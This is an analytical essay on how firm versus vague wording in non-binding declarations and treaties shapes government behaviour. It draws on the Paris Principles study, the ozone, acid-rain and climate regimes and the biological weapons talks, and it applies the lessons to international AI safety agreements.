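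The least careful company can thus weaken a promise it never signed and had no chance to veto. Underdal's law rests on the assumption that reluctant parties get their way because the others need their consent. Among competing AI developers, the others' fear of falling behind is enough. Legislation that covers every large developer in a market removes much of that fear, but only the fear of falling behind companies within the legislature's jurisdiction.

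## How governments responded to firm and vague wording in the Paris Principles

Vague wording matters only if governments would behave differently under firm wording, and they might not. A government that wants developers to test AI models may require tests however a declaration is worded, and one that doesn't may ignore a clear request as easily as a vague one, especially if the text isn't binding.

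Comparing treaties doesn't settle whether firm wording improves compliance, because negotiators tend to reserve flexible wording for provisions that governments expect to find hard. Governments may comply better with the firm provisions simply because those provisions are less demanding. A fair test requires a text whose drafters chose between "shall" and "may" without regard to difficulty. Linos and Pegram found one in the Paris Principles of 1991, which are unrelated to the Paris climate agreement or the Paris AI summit.

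The Principles describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, an independent public body that promotes and monitors human rights. These bodies advise on legislation, and most can also take complaints from victims of rights violations.

### A text written in three days

The UN called a workshop in Paris in October 1991 to get existing national institutions to cooperate more. Few expected it to produce a document, so many governments stayed away. The fifty participants came from 35 countries and mostly represented national institutions, campaign groups and international bodies. They spent the first two days describing how their institutions worked. Meanwhile, representatives of four institutions, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately wrote a draft. The full meeting adopted it on the last day without debate.

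The drafters based the text on the institutions they knew, mainly the French and Australian commissions. Hardly anyone at the meeting came from Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, single officials who investigate individual complaints. David Mason, an assistant to the Australian commissioner, recalled that they had not known the Spanish-speaking version of the office existed. The drafters therefore made powers typical of those ombudsmen optional or omitted them. They left out some other safeguards because they ran out of time.

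In December 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Principles unchanged and without a vote. Linos and Pegram report speculation that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing, and that a debate and a vote might have blocked the text. Adoption by consensus did not soften the wording, apparently because the governments with reasons to object were not paying attention.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1994) only "encourages" states to set up institutions, and recognises each state's right to choose the framework that suits it. The firm wording is in its annex. For example, an institution's mandate "shall be clearly set forth in a constitutional or legislative text". That scores two on the five-question test, for the actor (the state founding the institution) and the act. An institution "may be authorized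 to hear and consider complaints", which scores one because the act is optional.

### Three predictions

Linos and Pegram set out three theories of what such a difference in wording might do.

The first theory predicts no effect, because governments promise only what they already planned to do and other states have little reason to punish a government for mistreating its own residents. By this reasoning, a non-binding text on human rights should have even less influence than a treaty.

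Most negotiators hold some version of the second theory, which predicts that firm wording changes behaviour most, flexible wording changes it somewhat, and leaving a subject out has no effect. This is why a negotiator who can't get "shall" will settle for "may".

The third theory is Linos and Pegram's own. A government that wants credit for complying, but finds it burdensome, will concentrate on the firm provisions, where critics can easily spot a failure, and do less on the flexible ones, where it can always claim to have done enough. The effect should be strongest in authoritarian states, which want to impress critics at home and abroad but fear a powerful monitor. If the theory is right, a text could lead a government to do less on a flexible provision than it would have done without the text.

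### Comparing 22 safeguards in 107 countries

The study covers 22 safeguards that protect an institution's independence or give it useful powers. Law students recorded which safeguards each of 107 countries included when it founded its institution. Linos and Pegram then sorted the safeguards by how the Principles treated them. A second legal scholar repeated the sorting and agreed with them on 21 of the 22.

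| | Firm wording (8) | Flexible wording (9) | Not mentioned (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Basis in law; power to start investigations; advice on legislation | Individual complaints; power to compel evidence; no government representatives | No dismissal without cause; power to oversee prisons |
| Average share present in institutions founded before the meeting | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Controversy score at the meeting | 0.63 | 0.67 | Not discussed |
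| Difficulty, as experts rated it (out of 5) | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.22 |
| Importance, as experts rated it (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Difficulty is almost identical in the two columns, which suggests that the drafters did not keep firm wording for the easy safeguards. The 36 experts rated the firm safeguards as slightly more important, but they answered about two decades after the meeting, so the Principles may have shaped their views of what was important.

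### What governments did

The cleanest comparison covers only the 71 countries that founded institutions after the meeting. It compares safeguards within the same country, so a country's wealth or politics can't explain the result. Firm wording in the Principles roughly tripled the odds that a country would include a safeguard, compared with no mention of it. Flexible wording made no measurable difference. The table gives the estimated probability that a country included a typical safeguard, adjusted for characteristics of the safeguard and the country.

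| | Not mentioned | Firm wording |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 55% | 74% |
| Democracies | 60% | 73% |
| Authoritarian states | 42% | 81% |

These results contradict the first theory and half of the second. The Paris Principles were non-binding, and few governments had helped to write them. They still changed the design of public bodies around the world, but only on the points where their wording was firm.

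Linos and Pegram also compared these institutions with those that other countries had founded before the meeting. In the next table, p is the probability of seeing a change at least that large by chance if nothing had really changed.

| | Wording | Founded before | Founded after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | Firm | 65% | 78% | under 0.01 |
| All countries | Flexible | 65% | 58% | under 0.10 |
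| Democracies | Firm | 65% | 76% | under 0.10 |
| Democracies | Flexible | 65% | 64% | No real change |
| Authoritarian states | Firm | 65% | 81% | under 0.10 |
| Authoritarian states | Flexible | 64% | 44% | under 0.01 |

In authoritarian states, new institutions had on average about 1.3 more of the eight firm safeguards than older ones, but about 1.8 fewer of the nine flexible ones. They met the international standard more fully but had fewer safeguards overall. Across all countries, the gains and losses were closer to equal. Linos and Pegram's *Architects of Their Own Making* (2016), a companion article, found that institutions founded after the UN endorsed the Principles had just as many safeguards as earlier ones.

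The decline in authoritarian states is suggestive but not conclusive. It is based on 30 countries, and those that founded institutions earlier were not the same countries as those that did so later, though they were similar in wealth, democracy and human rights. Safeguards that the Principles didn't mention also became rarer in authoritarian states, and that decline can't be distinguished in the data from the decline in flexibly worded safeguards. These governments may have been leaving out safeguards wherever the text allowed it. If so, the flexible wording failed to protect safeguards but didn't cause their removal.

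The finding that flexible wording is no better than omission is better supported, but the estimates still allow for flexible wording to have raised or lowered the chance of adoption by up to seven or eight percentage points. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the calculation treats countries as the independent cases, but the wording varies across only 22 safeguards. Linos and Pegram partly address this by checking each safeguard separately. Nearly every firmly worded safeguard that had room to spread did so, while few of the others did.

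### Chile and the power to hear complaints

Chile was a hard case for the theory because it had another model to copy. Most Latin American countries had an ombudsman, and without the Principles Chile would probably have followed its neighbours. Conservatives had delayed a human rights institution for years, worried that it would revisit the Pinochet dictatorship and press for repeal of the amnesty laws. In 2009 Chile finally created a commission on the Paris model, with several firmly worded safeguards that were rare in the region, such as seats for civil society and a mandate to work with international organisations.

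Chile's national human rights institution could not hear individual complaints. Before 1991, 94% of national institutions had this power, but the Paris Principles made it optional. Antonio Viera-Gallo, the minister responsible, told legislators that it was not indispensable under the Principles. The UN human rights office's regional representative objected that Chile would have the only such institution in Latin America without that power. Chilean campaigners argued against a strict reading of the Principles because regional custom was more generous.

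Conservative opposition might have produced a weak institution anyway, so the Principles may have been the excuse for it rather than the reason. The minister could also have made nearly the same argument if the Principles had not mentioned complaints, so the drafters gained nothing in Chile by including them.

The omission probably mattered. A later article by Linos and Pegram, *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), concludes that the power to hear complaints is particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad support. The Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* reports that annual cases at Peru's ombudsman, which has this power, rose from 16,478 in 1997 to 130,616 in 2016, but cautions that the link between complaints and effectiveness is not straightforward.

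### Why an AI text might work differently

The Paris Principles are one text on one subject, and frontier AI differs from it in several ways that matter.

Linos and Pegram measured what governments wrote into founding documents, which is easier to change than conduct. A government can grant an institution every power on the list and then underfund it. Some evidence suggests that design matters in practice. The experts in the 2016 study rated institutions with more safeguards as more effective, including those in authoritarian states. But *National human rights institutions*, which uses data on 187 of these bodies, finds that some succeed without full legal independence and that independence in practice matters most. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a founding document is a published safety framework. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments produced one, but many of the promises in these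 frameworks were vague.

Setting up a human rights office is also cheap. An authoritarian government may suffer politically if the office does its job, but a developer that holds back a frontier model could lose revenue and its lead. A government that restrains its AI developers may also worry about falling behind other countries, a risk that a strong human rights monitor doesn't create.

Linos and Pegram think that theirs was a hard case for finding effects of wording, and that the effects elsewhere should be at least as large. In arms control, for instance, a state can offer to comply for as long as its rival does, an incentive that human rights agreements lack. This argument applies to AI only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. If they can't, a suspected breach by one government gives another a reason to breach as well. With firm wording, each side at least knows what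 to look for, so such wording may well be necessary for this kind of bargain, though it is unlikely to be enough.

A network of national institutions also grades its members against the Principles. Those with every firmly worded safeguard got an "A", which brings speaking rights in some UN bodies. No foreign aid or lending seems to have depended directly on the grade, but Linos and Pegram suspect that it helped the firm safeguards spread. Nobody grades compliance with most AI declarations, so firm wording alone might achieve less in them.

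The wording of the Paris Principles is closer to that of some AI texts than others. The Principles mostly use "shall" for firm provisions and "may" for flexible ones, so the results are more relevant to optional duties than to loose terms such as "appropriate testing". One provision counted as firm is itself loosely worded, calling for "as broad a mandate as possible".

Governments had almost no part in drafting the Principles. They may take a flexible clause more seriously after months of bargaining over it, and Linos and Pegram concede that their finding on flexible wording might not apply to ordinary negotiations.

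### Later evidence and what it suggests for AI

Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, studied the pledges governments set for themselves under the Paris climate agreement. They found that ambiguity encourages cautious pledges, which governments then keep more often. High compliance with a vague system can therefore mean that governments promised little. They also suggest that some states with ambiguous targets would promise more if there were less ambiguity. In the same way, the keenest of the five states might promise more if it knew what its rivals meant by "appropriate". Edry (2020), in *Shallow commitments may bite deep*, argues that domestic politics can give even flexible, shallow commitments some force. In Linos and Pegram's data, however, flexible wording had no clear effect even in democracies, where voters and campaigners have the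 most room to use it.

Evidence on AI companies is consistent with the pessimistic reading. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies' actions on a set of often vague pledges from 2023. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60%. Companies that already had safety programmes had more actions to show, and the pledges did not bring the rest up to the same level. But the scores partly reflect what companies chose to publish, and some companies had more reason than others to invest in the safety of frontier models.

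The study of the Paris Principles suggests that a non-binding AI text can still influence governments, since the Principles' firm requests changed what governments did even though they had no legal duty to comply. It also suggests that vague phrases such as "as appropriate act" in the Bletchley Declaration may have no more effect than leaving the subject out, particularly on the governments that most need persuading.

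Another risk of mixing firm and vague wording is that governments will meet the firm requirements and neglect the vague ones. The Council of Europe's convention firmly requires governments to report within two years but only vaguely requires them to address the risks from companies. If Linos and Pegram are right, reluctant governments will report on time and do little about companies. A declaration that firmly required developers to publish frameworks but left testing to their judgement might likewise lead to good documents and less testing.

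Firm wording could also discourage states from taking part. Linos and Pegram looked at a dozen countries where they would have expected active institutions but found none. War, dictatorship or isolation explained most of these cases. They found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have acted sooner if the firm provisions had been more flexible. Of the three, only China's absence would do much harm to an agreement on frontier AI, because China is a pivotal state.

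Negotiators who accept a flexible clause often hope to make it firmer later. The study can't show whether they succeed because it records each institution only once, at its founding.

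## Air pollution, ozone and climate treaties

Three environmental regimes show how vague wording can change over several decades. Governments adopted a convention on air pollution in Europe and North America in 1979, one on the ozone layer in 1985 and one on climate change in 1992. Each is a framework convention that required very little at first and left specific duties to later protocols. The ozone rules went from an unspecified promise to a near-total ban within eleven years. Sulphur limits came more slowly and at first applied only to the governments that wanted them. The climate rules became strict for some countries and then loosened, and in November 2026 the parties could not agree on a main text.

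### From "appropriate measures" to a ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s two chemists proposed that CFCs could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet rays. Nobody had yet seen this happen outside a laboratory when governments began negotiating, as DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. In the Vienna Convention, governments promised only to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention does not require them to cut anything, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

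The table follows the main CFCs in developed countries and scores each version on the five-question test.

| Date | Duty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985, Vienna | Take "appropriate measures" | 1 |
| September 1987, Montreal | Halve consumption from its 1986 level by 1999 | 4 |
| June 1990, London | End consumption by 2000 | 5 |
| November 1992, Copenhagen | End consumption by 1996 | 5 |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did not say how to deal with a party that broke its limits, because governments put off that decision. They had a procedure by 1990. The treaty's definitions are exact. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and production excludes whatever a country destroys or turns into other chemicals.

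Unusually, the halving would also take effect by default under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol*, and its opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority of the parties to stop it.

Even the ban contains a vague word, because countries may keep using CFCs for purposes that the parties agree are "essential". A government deciding alone could have interpreted that word very broadly, but in 1992 the parties set up a process for judging applications, and DeSombre reports that they rejected a number of them.

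### How a majority can tighten the limits

Most environmental treaties change slowly because every amendment needs ratification and binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, adds new chemicals through amendments of this kind. By September 1999, 170 states had joined the protocol, but only 136 had accepted the 1990 amendment and 99 the 1992 amendment.

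For chemicals already on the list, the parties can use a faster procedure called adjustment:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they have exhausted all efforts, they can vote. A proposal needs two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
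5. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it.

Bélanger and Morin surveyed 491 ways of amending environmental agreements in *Treaty amendment procedures*, so such procedures are common enough. DeSombre considers the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure radical because it binds governments that objected, and she finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about it. Many of the biggest changes to the protocol were made through adjustments rather than amendments. For example, an adjustment changed the limit on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from a freeze to a ban starting in 1994.

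Under the 1987 voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could have blocked a proposal together. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced this requirement with separate majorities of rich and poor countries. Each group can now block a proposal, but no single country can, however much it consumes.

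The parties to the ozone treaty adjusted its limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, apparently by consensus every time. If so, the best-known example of tightening limits by majority vote is a series of consensus decisions. The voting rule may still have mattered, because the wish to avoid a vote pushes countries towards agreement, according to Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*. But nobody can measure the effect of an unused threat to vote, and the ozone parties had other good reasons to agree.

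### Trade limits, money and substitutes

One reason was trade. Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from states outside the protocol from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to list products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from those states. A state outside the protocol could escape the bans by showing that it complied with the limits.

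The trade bans changed what a government gained by refusing to join. Normally, a government that refuses keeps its existing trade and also benefits from other countries' cuts. Under the bans, it lost suppliers and customers, and it lost more with each new member. The 1990 amendment closed a gap by treating a party that had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. A government could still decline an amendment, but it would then face the trade bans.

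Poorer countries also got extra time and money to comply. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. A new Multilateral Fund would pay their "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of switching. The amendment states that their ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation". China and India, which had stayed out of the 1987 protocol, both joined within two years of the London meeting. Gallagher, who studied the 1990 changes, saw them as setting the pattern for later environmental bargains between rich and poor countries.

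DeSombre rejects the common explanation that the protocol succeeded because chemical companies already had substitutes in 1987 and stood to gain from a ban. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when the Vienna Convention had been signed and talks on a protocol were under way. That year an industry alliance predicted that fully satisfactory alternatives would not appear "in the foreseeable future". By 1988 DuPont and AT&T were announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses.

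On this account, companies developed the substitutes because of the rule. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so developing them made sense only if customers would have to buy them. American companies also expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. But a company that resumed research in 1986 must have thought it could succeed, and CFCs were a small group of man-made chemicals with a limited range of uses. DeSombre herself calls the treaty "remarkably particular".

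### Sulphur cuts for the willing

The 1979 air pollution convention dealt with pollution that crossed borders, such as sulphur from one country's coal-fired power stations that fell as acid rain on another's lakes and forests. The parties undertook to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible", which scores one point because it names the actor.

In 1985 about twenty of the convention's members signed a protocol in Helsinki. Each promised to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. That promise scores at least four. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. Hovi and Sprinz note that changing the convention itself takes consensus, but a protocol binds only the states that join it. The objectors therefore had no need to block this one.

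A uniform 30% cut was easy to understand but a bit arbitrary, since it ignored how much the cut would cost and which lakes it would save. A second sulphur protocol in 1994 gave each country its own target, based partly on how much acid the affected land and water could tolerate. Britain signed that one and agreed to cut its emissions by 80% from 1980 levels by 2010.

Britain changed its position partly because of negotiations in another forum, the European Community, over limits on emissions from large power plants in the 1980s. The decision had to be unanimous, and Britain was the least willing member. Hovi and Sprinz describe how the other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone. Britain still had a veto, but it was not prepared to be the only government using one, and it eventually gave way.

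Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, draws a different lesson from European acid rain. Governments were wary of binding promises they might be unable to keep, and non-binding ones let them set more ambitious goals. In the parallel talks on North Sea pollution, regular ministerial conferences and reviews of progress turned such goals into workable plans. This supports soft law but not vague wording, because a government can miss an ambitious goal only if the goal is clear.

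### The climate convention's missing voting rule

The ozone convention and the 1992 climate convention were both vague about emissions. The ozone convention specified how the parties would make later rules, including by vote if consensus failed, while the climate convention left the voting rule for later. Under the climate convention, developed countries committed to measures "with the aim of" returning to their 1990 emissions. That wording scores two points, one for the actor and one for the level.

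The convention required the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, so any government could block a rule that allowed majority voting. Joanna Depledge writes in Carbon Brief that the draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, which was standard in UN treaties. Members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected that all substantive decisions should require consensus. She adds that lobbyists with links to American fossil-fuel interests passed notes to OPEC delegates during meetings, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

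Like the oil exporters, the United States and some European countries obstructed the voting rule. They wanted consensus for decisions about money, because developing countries could otherwise outvote the donors. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including money, which the donors could not accept. The voting rule has stayed in draft ever since. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around the deadlock by amending the convention, which three quarters of the parties can do by vote. They never found enough support, and many governments that complain about consensus seem to value their own veto.

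### Strict targets at Kyoto, self-set targets in Paris

The climate talks produced a precise text despite the missing rule. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, each developed country accepted a numerical limit on its emissions for 2008 to 2012, and the limits averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. Together with expert reviews and a compliance committee, those limits score five. Every state at the conference had a veto, but most were developing countries, which had no targets and so no reason to use it.

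The Kyoto Protocol's strict rules limited its coverage. The United States never ratified it, Canada later withdrew, and Victor notes that most of the growth in emissions was in countries the protocol exempted. Strict rules for a shrinking share of emissions could not last, and attempts to agree a successor collapsed in Copenhagen in 2009, when six countries openly opposed the text that the major powers had negotiated.

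The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach, requiring nearly every country to submit a pledge every five years but letting each decide what to promise. The duty to submit scores three points because it specifies who must act, what they must do and when, much like the AI companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

The Paris Agreement nearly failed over one verb. The final draft stated that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American officials feared that this would create a new legal duty that needed the Senate's approval, which they had no hope of getting. They insisted on "should", the word used for developing countries in the same paragraph. An official read out the change in a list of technical corrections, and the president of the conference declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging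 Nicaragua's request to speak.

The sentence scores two either way, because the test doesn't measure how binding a duty is. The other governments accepted a major concession without debate because it was presented as a correction. They might have refused if asked to reopen the paragraph, since each had its own list of words to change.

### Fossil fuels from Glasgow to Antalya

Since Paris, much of the argument at the yearly climate conferences has been about naming the cause of the problem.

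| Conference | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | "Phaseout" of coal becomes "phase down" in the last minutes |
| Dubai, 2023 | Countries are called on to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels" |
| Belém, 2025 | No mention of a roadmap for the transition in the adopted decision |
| Antalya, 2026 | No main decision |

The change in Glasgow from "phase-out" to "phase-down", which China, India and South Africa wanted, made the text vaguer as well as weaker, because a phase-down does not have to end at zero. The Dubai wording scores one. It covers oil and gas as well as coal, which is an advance, but "contribute to" does not give any government a particular task.

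In Belém, supporters tried and failed to add a plan for carrying out the Dubai decision. Small island states and several Latin American countries backed the idea early, and Colombia and the Brazilian hosts promoted it, according to The Global Observatory's *The Path to Transitioning away from Fossil Fuels after COP30* (2025). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records Colombia's protest in the closing meeting that it could not support "an outcome that ignores science".

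A year later in Antalya, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a "pact" that did not mention fossil fuels directly. It "recalled" the Dubai decision as a whole, according to *The Pacific COP that wasn't* (Goodfellow, 2026), a campaigner's account. *COP31* (Das, 2026) reports that a late draft also backed carbon capture on a very large scale. The conference president, Murat Kurum, told delegates that "everyone can find themselves in this text", which fairly describes constructive ambiguity. *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes both this remark and his later admission that there was no agreement.

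The European Union, Britain, Norway, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those who objected to the text because they thought it too weak (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026, *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*). Unusually, the most enthusiastic parties used the veto to block vague wording.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the pact's collapse. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels and a larger one that refused a text without it. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by an organisation critical of rich countries' climate policies, blames the EU. Its unnamed sources doubted the EU's claim that 130 countries supported a roadmap and counted more than 100 developing countries in groups that did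 not. Many of these countries were ready to adopt the pact even though it was weak on finance. Because there was no vote, there is no tally to settle the dispute.

The refusal contrasts with the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where a day earlier the pro-treaty governments had given up the words "negotiate" and "protocol" to keep Russia on board. Failure would have had more serious consequences in Geneva because the mandate was running out, which may explain much of the difference. In Antalya, the Dubai wording would stand regardless, the conference would meet again the next year, and a draft rule of procedure automatically carries over unfinished items. The parties also adopted many smaller decisions, so rejecting the pact did not end the process.

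About 80 governments went ahead outside the formal talks and signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The target has a number and a date, but it doesn't specify how much any one country must do. Victor makes the same complaint about the temperature goals in the Paris Agreement, for which "no single country is accountable". A collective target can look precise and still leave every government free to wait for the others.

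### Tighter wording and lower emissions

In the ozone regime, strict wording coincided with lower emissions. Most rich countries stopped using the chemicals sooner than the protocol required. IISD reports that the ozone layer is healing, and that the original measures may also avert up to 1°C of global warming by 2050. Taxes also helped. The United States taxed CFCs from 1990, and by the mid-1990s the tax had roughly tripled the price of many of them. Some analysts give taxes more credit than the treaty's limits, though DeSombre doubts that the taxes would have existed without the treaty. Smuggling grew at the same time, and one industry estimate from the 1990s attributed up to a fifth of the CFCs in use to the black market.

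The effect of the sulphur protocol is harder to interpret. The countries that joined it in 1985 cut their emissions by more than half by 1993, well beyond the 30% they had promised. Britain, which had promised nothing, cut its own by roughly a third. Some signatories had probably planned such cuts already, and power companies were moving away from coal for other reasons. The protocol may have pushed some governments further, but the 30% target by itself probably explains only a small part of the fall.

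The climate treaties became much more precise with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but global emissions kept rising. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by more than half between 1990 and 2012, the last year of Kyoto's first targets. Most of the countries with targets met them, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc. The problem can therefore get worse even when a text scores five and nearly all the countries bound by it comply.

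### Starting broad or starting deep

Many diplomats defend vague, inclusive agreements as a first step. They argue that governments that meet regularly learn more about the problem, come to trust each other and accept duties they would have refused at the start. DeSombre credits the ozone regime's two-stage structure with producing a stronger agreement, sooner, than negotiators would have reached by waiting until they could agree on serious cuts. Victor hopes the Paris Agreement's flexible pledges will similarly "beget more confidence and a willingness to do more". The model is the world trade regime, which began in the 1940s with simple deals that suited each government and deepened over successive rounds of negotiation.

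The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, tested this view against the record of multilateral environmental agreements in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). They asked whether agreements that began with a broad membership and soft commitments became deep, which in Downs's work means making states depart a long way from what they would have done without the agreement. They found little support for the idea.

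An earlier mathematical model by Downs, David Rocke and Barsoom (1998) suggests why. If a few keen states set the rules and then admit only those willing to accept them, the agreement ends up deeper than if everyone joins at the start, because reluctant states have no say in the original terms. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs also disagreed with scholars who doubted that agreements need enforcement.

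The historical test doesn't prove that a narrower start would have done better in the same cases. Governments may choose a broad, vague start because a problem is hard, and agreements on hard problems would tend to stay shallow however they began. The result is still evidence against expecting vague texts to tighten by themselves.

The successes also fit the sceptics' view better than they first appear to. Only about twenty governments signed the ozone convention when it opened, and 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both treaties now have 198 parties, but most joined after the strict rules, the trade limits and the fund were in place or on the way. The trade regime began with 23 governments. The sulphur protocol started with willing governments and later drew in Britain. The climate regime is the only one here that began with nearly every government, and its rules have tightened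 least.

Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) later showed that the trade-off between membership and depth in such models depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' duties. The ten-year delay for developing countries in the ozone regime works this way, and so did the separate national targets in the 1994 sulphur protocol.

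Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*. Specific obligations did reduce the number of countries that joined. Monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance increased participation substantially. So precision does seem to cost members, but a treaty can win some of them back with money, and drafters may be giving up monitoring for nothing. (Governments may mind monitoring less where they expect to comply anyway, which would make it look harmless.)

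### What was present where the rules tightened

| Condition | Ozone | European sulphur | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority can tighten existing limits for all parties | Yes, if consensus fails | No | No |
| The willing can go ahead without the others | Yes | Yes, through protocols | Yes, but with much of the problem left out |
| Staying out is costly | Yes, because of trade bans | Only through pressure from neighbours | Mostly not |
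| Reluctant countries get help | Yes, from a dedicated fund | Some, through side deals in the European Community | Some, with constant disputes over the amount |
| Producers can profit from the change | Yes, soon after the first limits | Partly | In some industries, but not for oil exporters |
| Scientific knowledge improved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parties report figures in agreed units | Yes | Yes | Yes |

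The last two conditions were present in all three regimes, so they can't explain why the climate rules lag behind. That counts against the idea that knowledge alone will make a vague text more precise. Climate scientists know far more than they did in 1992, but this has not changed the minds of governments that depend on oil revenue.

The effects of the other conditions are harder to separate. The ozone regime met all of them and addressed an easier problem, so we cannot tell how it would have fared without the voting rule or the trade bans. Sulphur limits tightened without either, which suggests that no single device is essential. Britain could afford to clean up its power stations once it decided to. A government that depends on oil exports would lose far more from an effective climate treaty, and probably no fund could cover the difference.

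## Arms control treaties that tightened and ones that did not

Vague wording is riskier in arms control than in environmental treaties, because a government that gives up a weapon while a rival secretly keeps it may lose a war. Powerful states are also harder to compensate for what they give up. Even so, 35 states tightened military commitments by consensus in 1986. Other governments got stricter rules by leaving a consensus forum, or got a blocked treaty adopted by putting it to a vote. The ban on biological weapons still has a gap that dates from 1972.

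### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention scores four points on the five-question test, for the actor, the act, the amount and the deadline, because it gave each party nine months to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful use. The ban itself is a little looser, covering germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory growing anthrax to test a vaccine can look much like one growing it for a bomb, so a breach often depends on intent, which is hard to observe.

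The Biological Weapons Convention does not assign anyone to check compliance. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme that breached it, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Soviet leaders knew what the convention prohibited but did not expect to be caught.

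In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. By the spring of 2001 the chair had a compromise text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the visits would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Other governments also had doubts, but the American refusal ended the talks. The United States preferred no protocol to a vaguer one, so its veto did not lead to vaguer wording.

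The parties returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). The group is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and report to a review conference in 2027. By late August, 93.5% of the draft had at least informal agreement, according to CBW Events' daily report *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

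That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they are. All the agreement is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August delegations reopened paragraphs they had accepted in informal meetings. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest subjects, including whether the new bodies would themselves need consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States also held up several passages.

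The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote international cooperation, but it would not bring inspectors even if the talks fully succeeded. In August, negotiators were still discussing what future talks on verification might cover.

The draft shows some familiar effects of consensus. India recalled that contributions to a fund for poorer countries were originally going to be compulsory, but became voluntary as negotiators looked for agreement. An earlier version would have "endorsed" biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. By August the verb was "acknowledge", Iran proposed "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence.

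One ambiguity was accidental. In 2011 the parties encouraged each other to report on their cooperation "at least biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years, and they repeated the phrase in 2016. The text in the other five official languages meant every two years, but delegates did not correct the English until August 2026.

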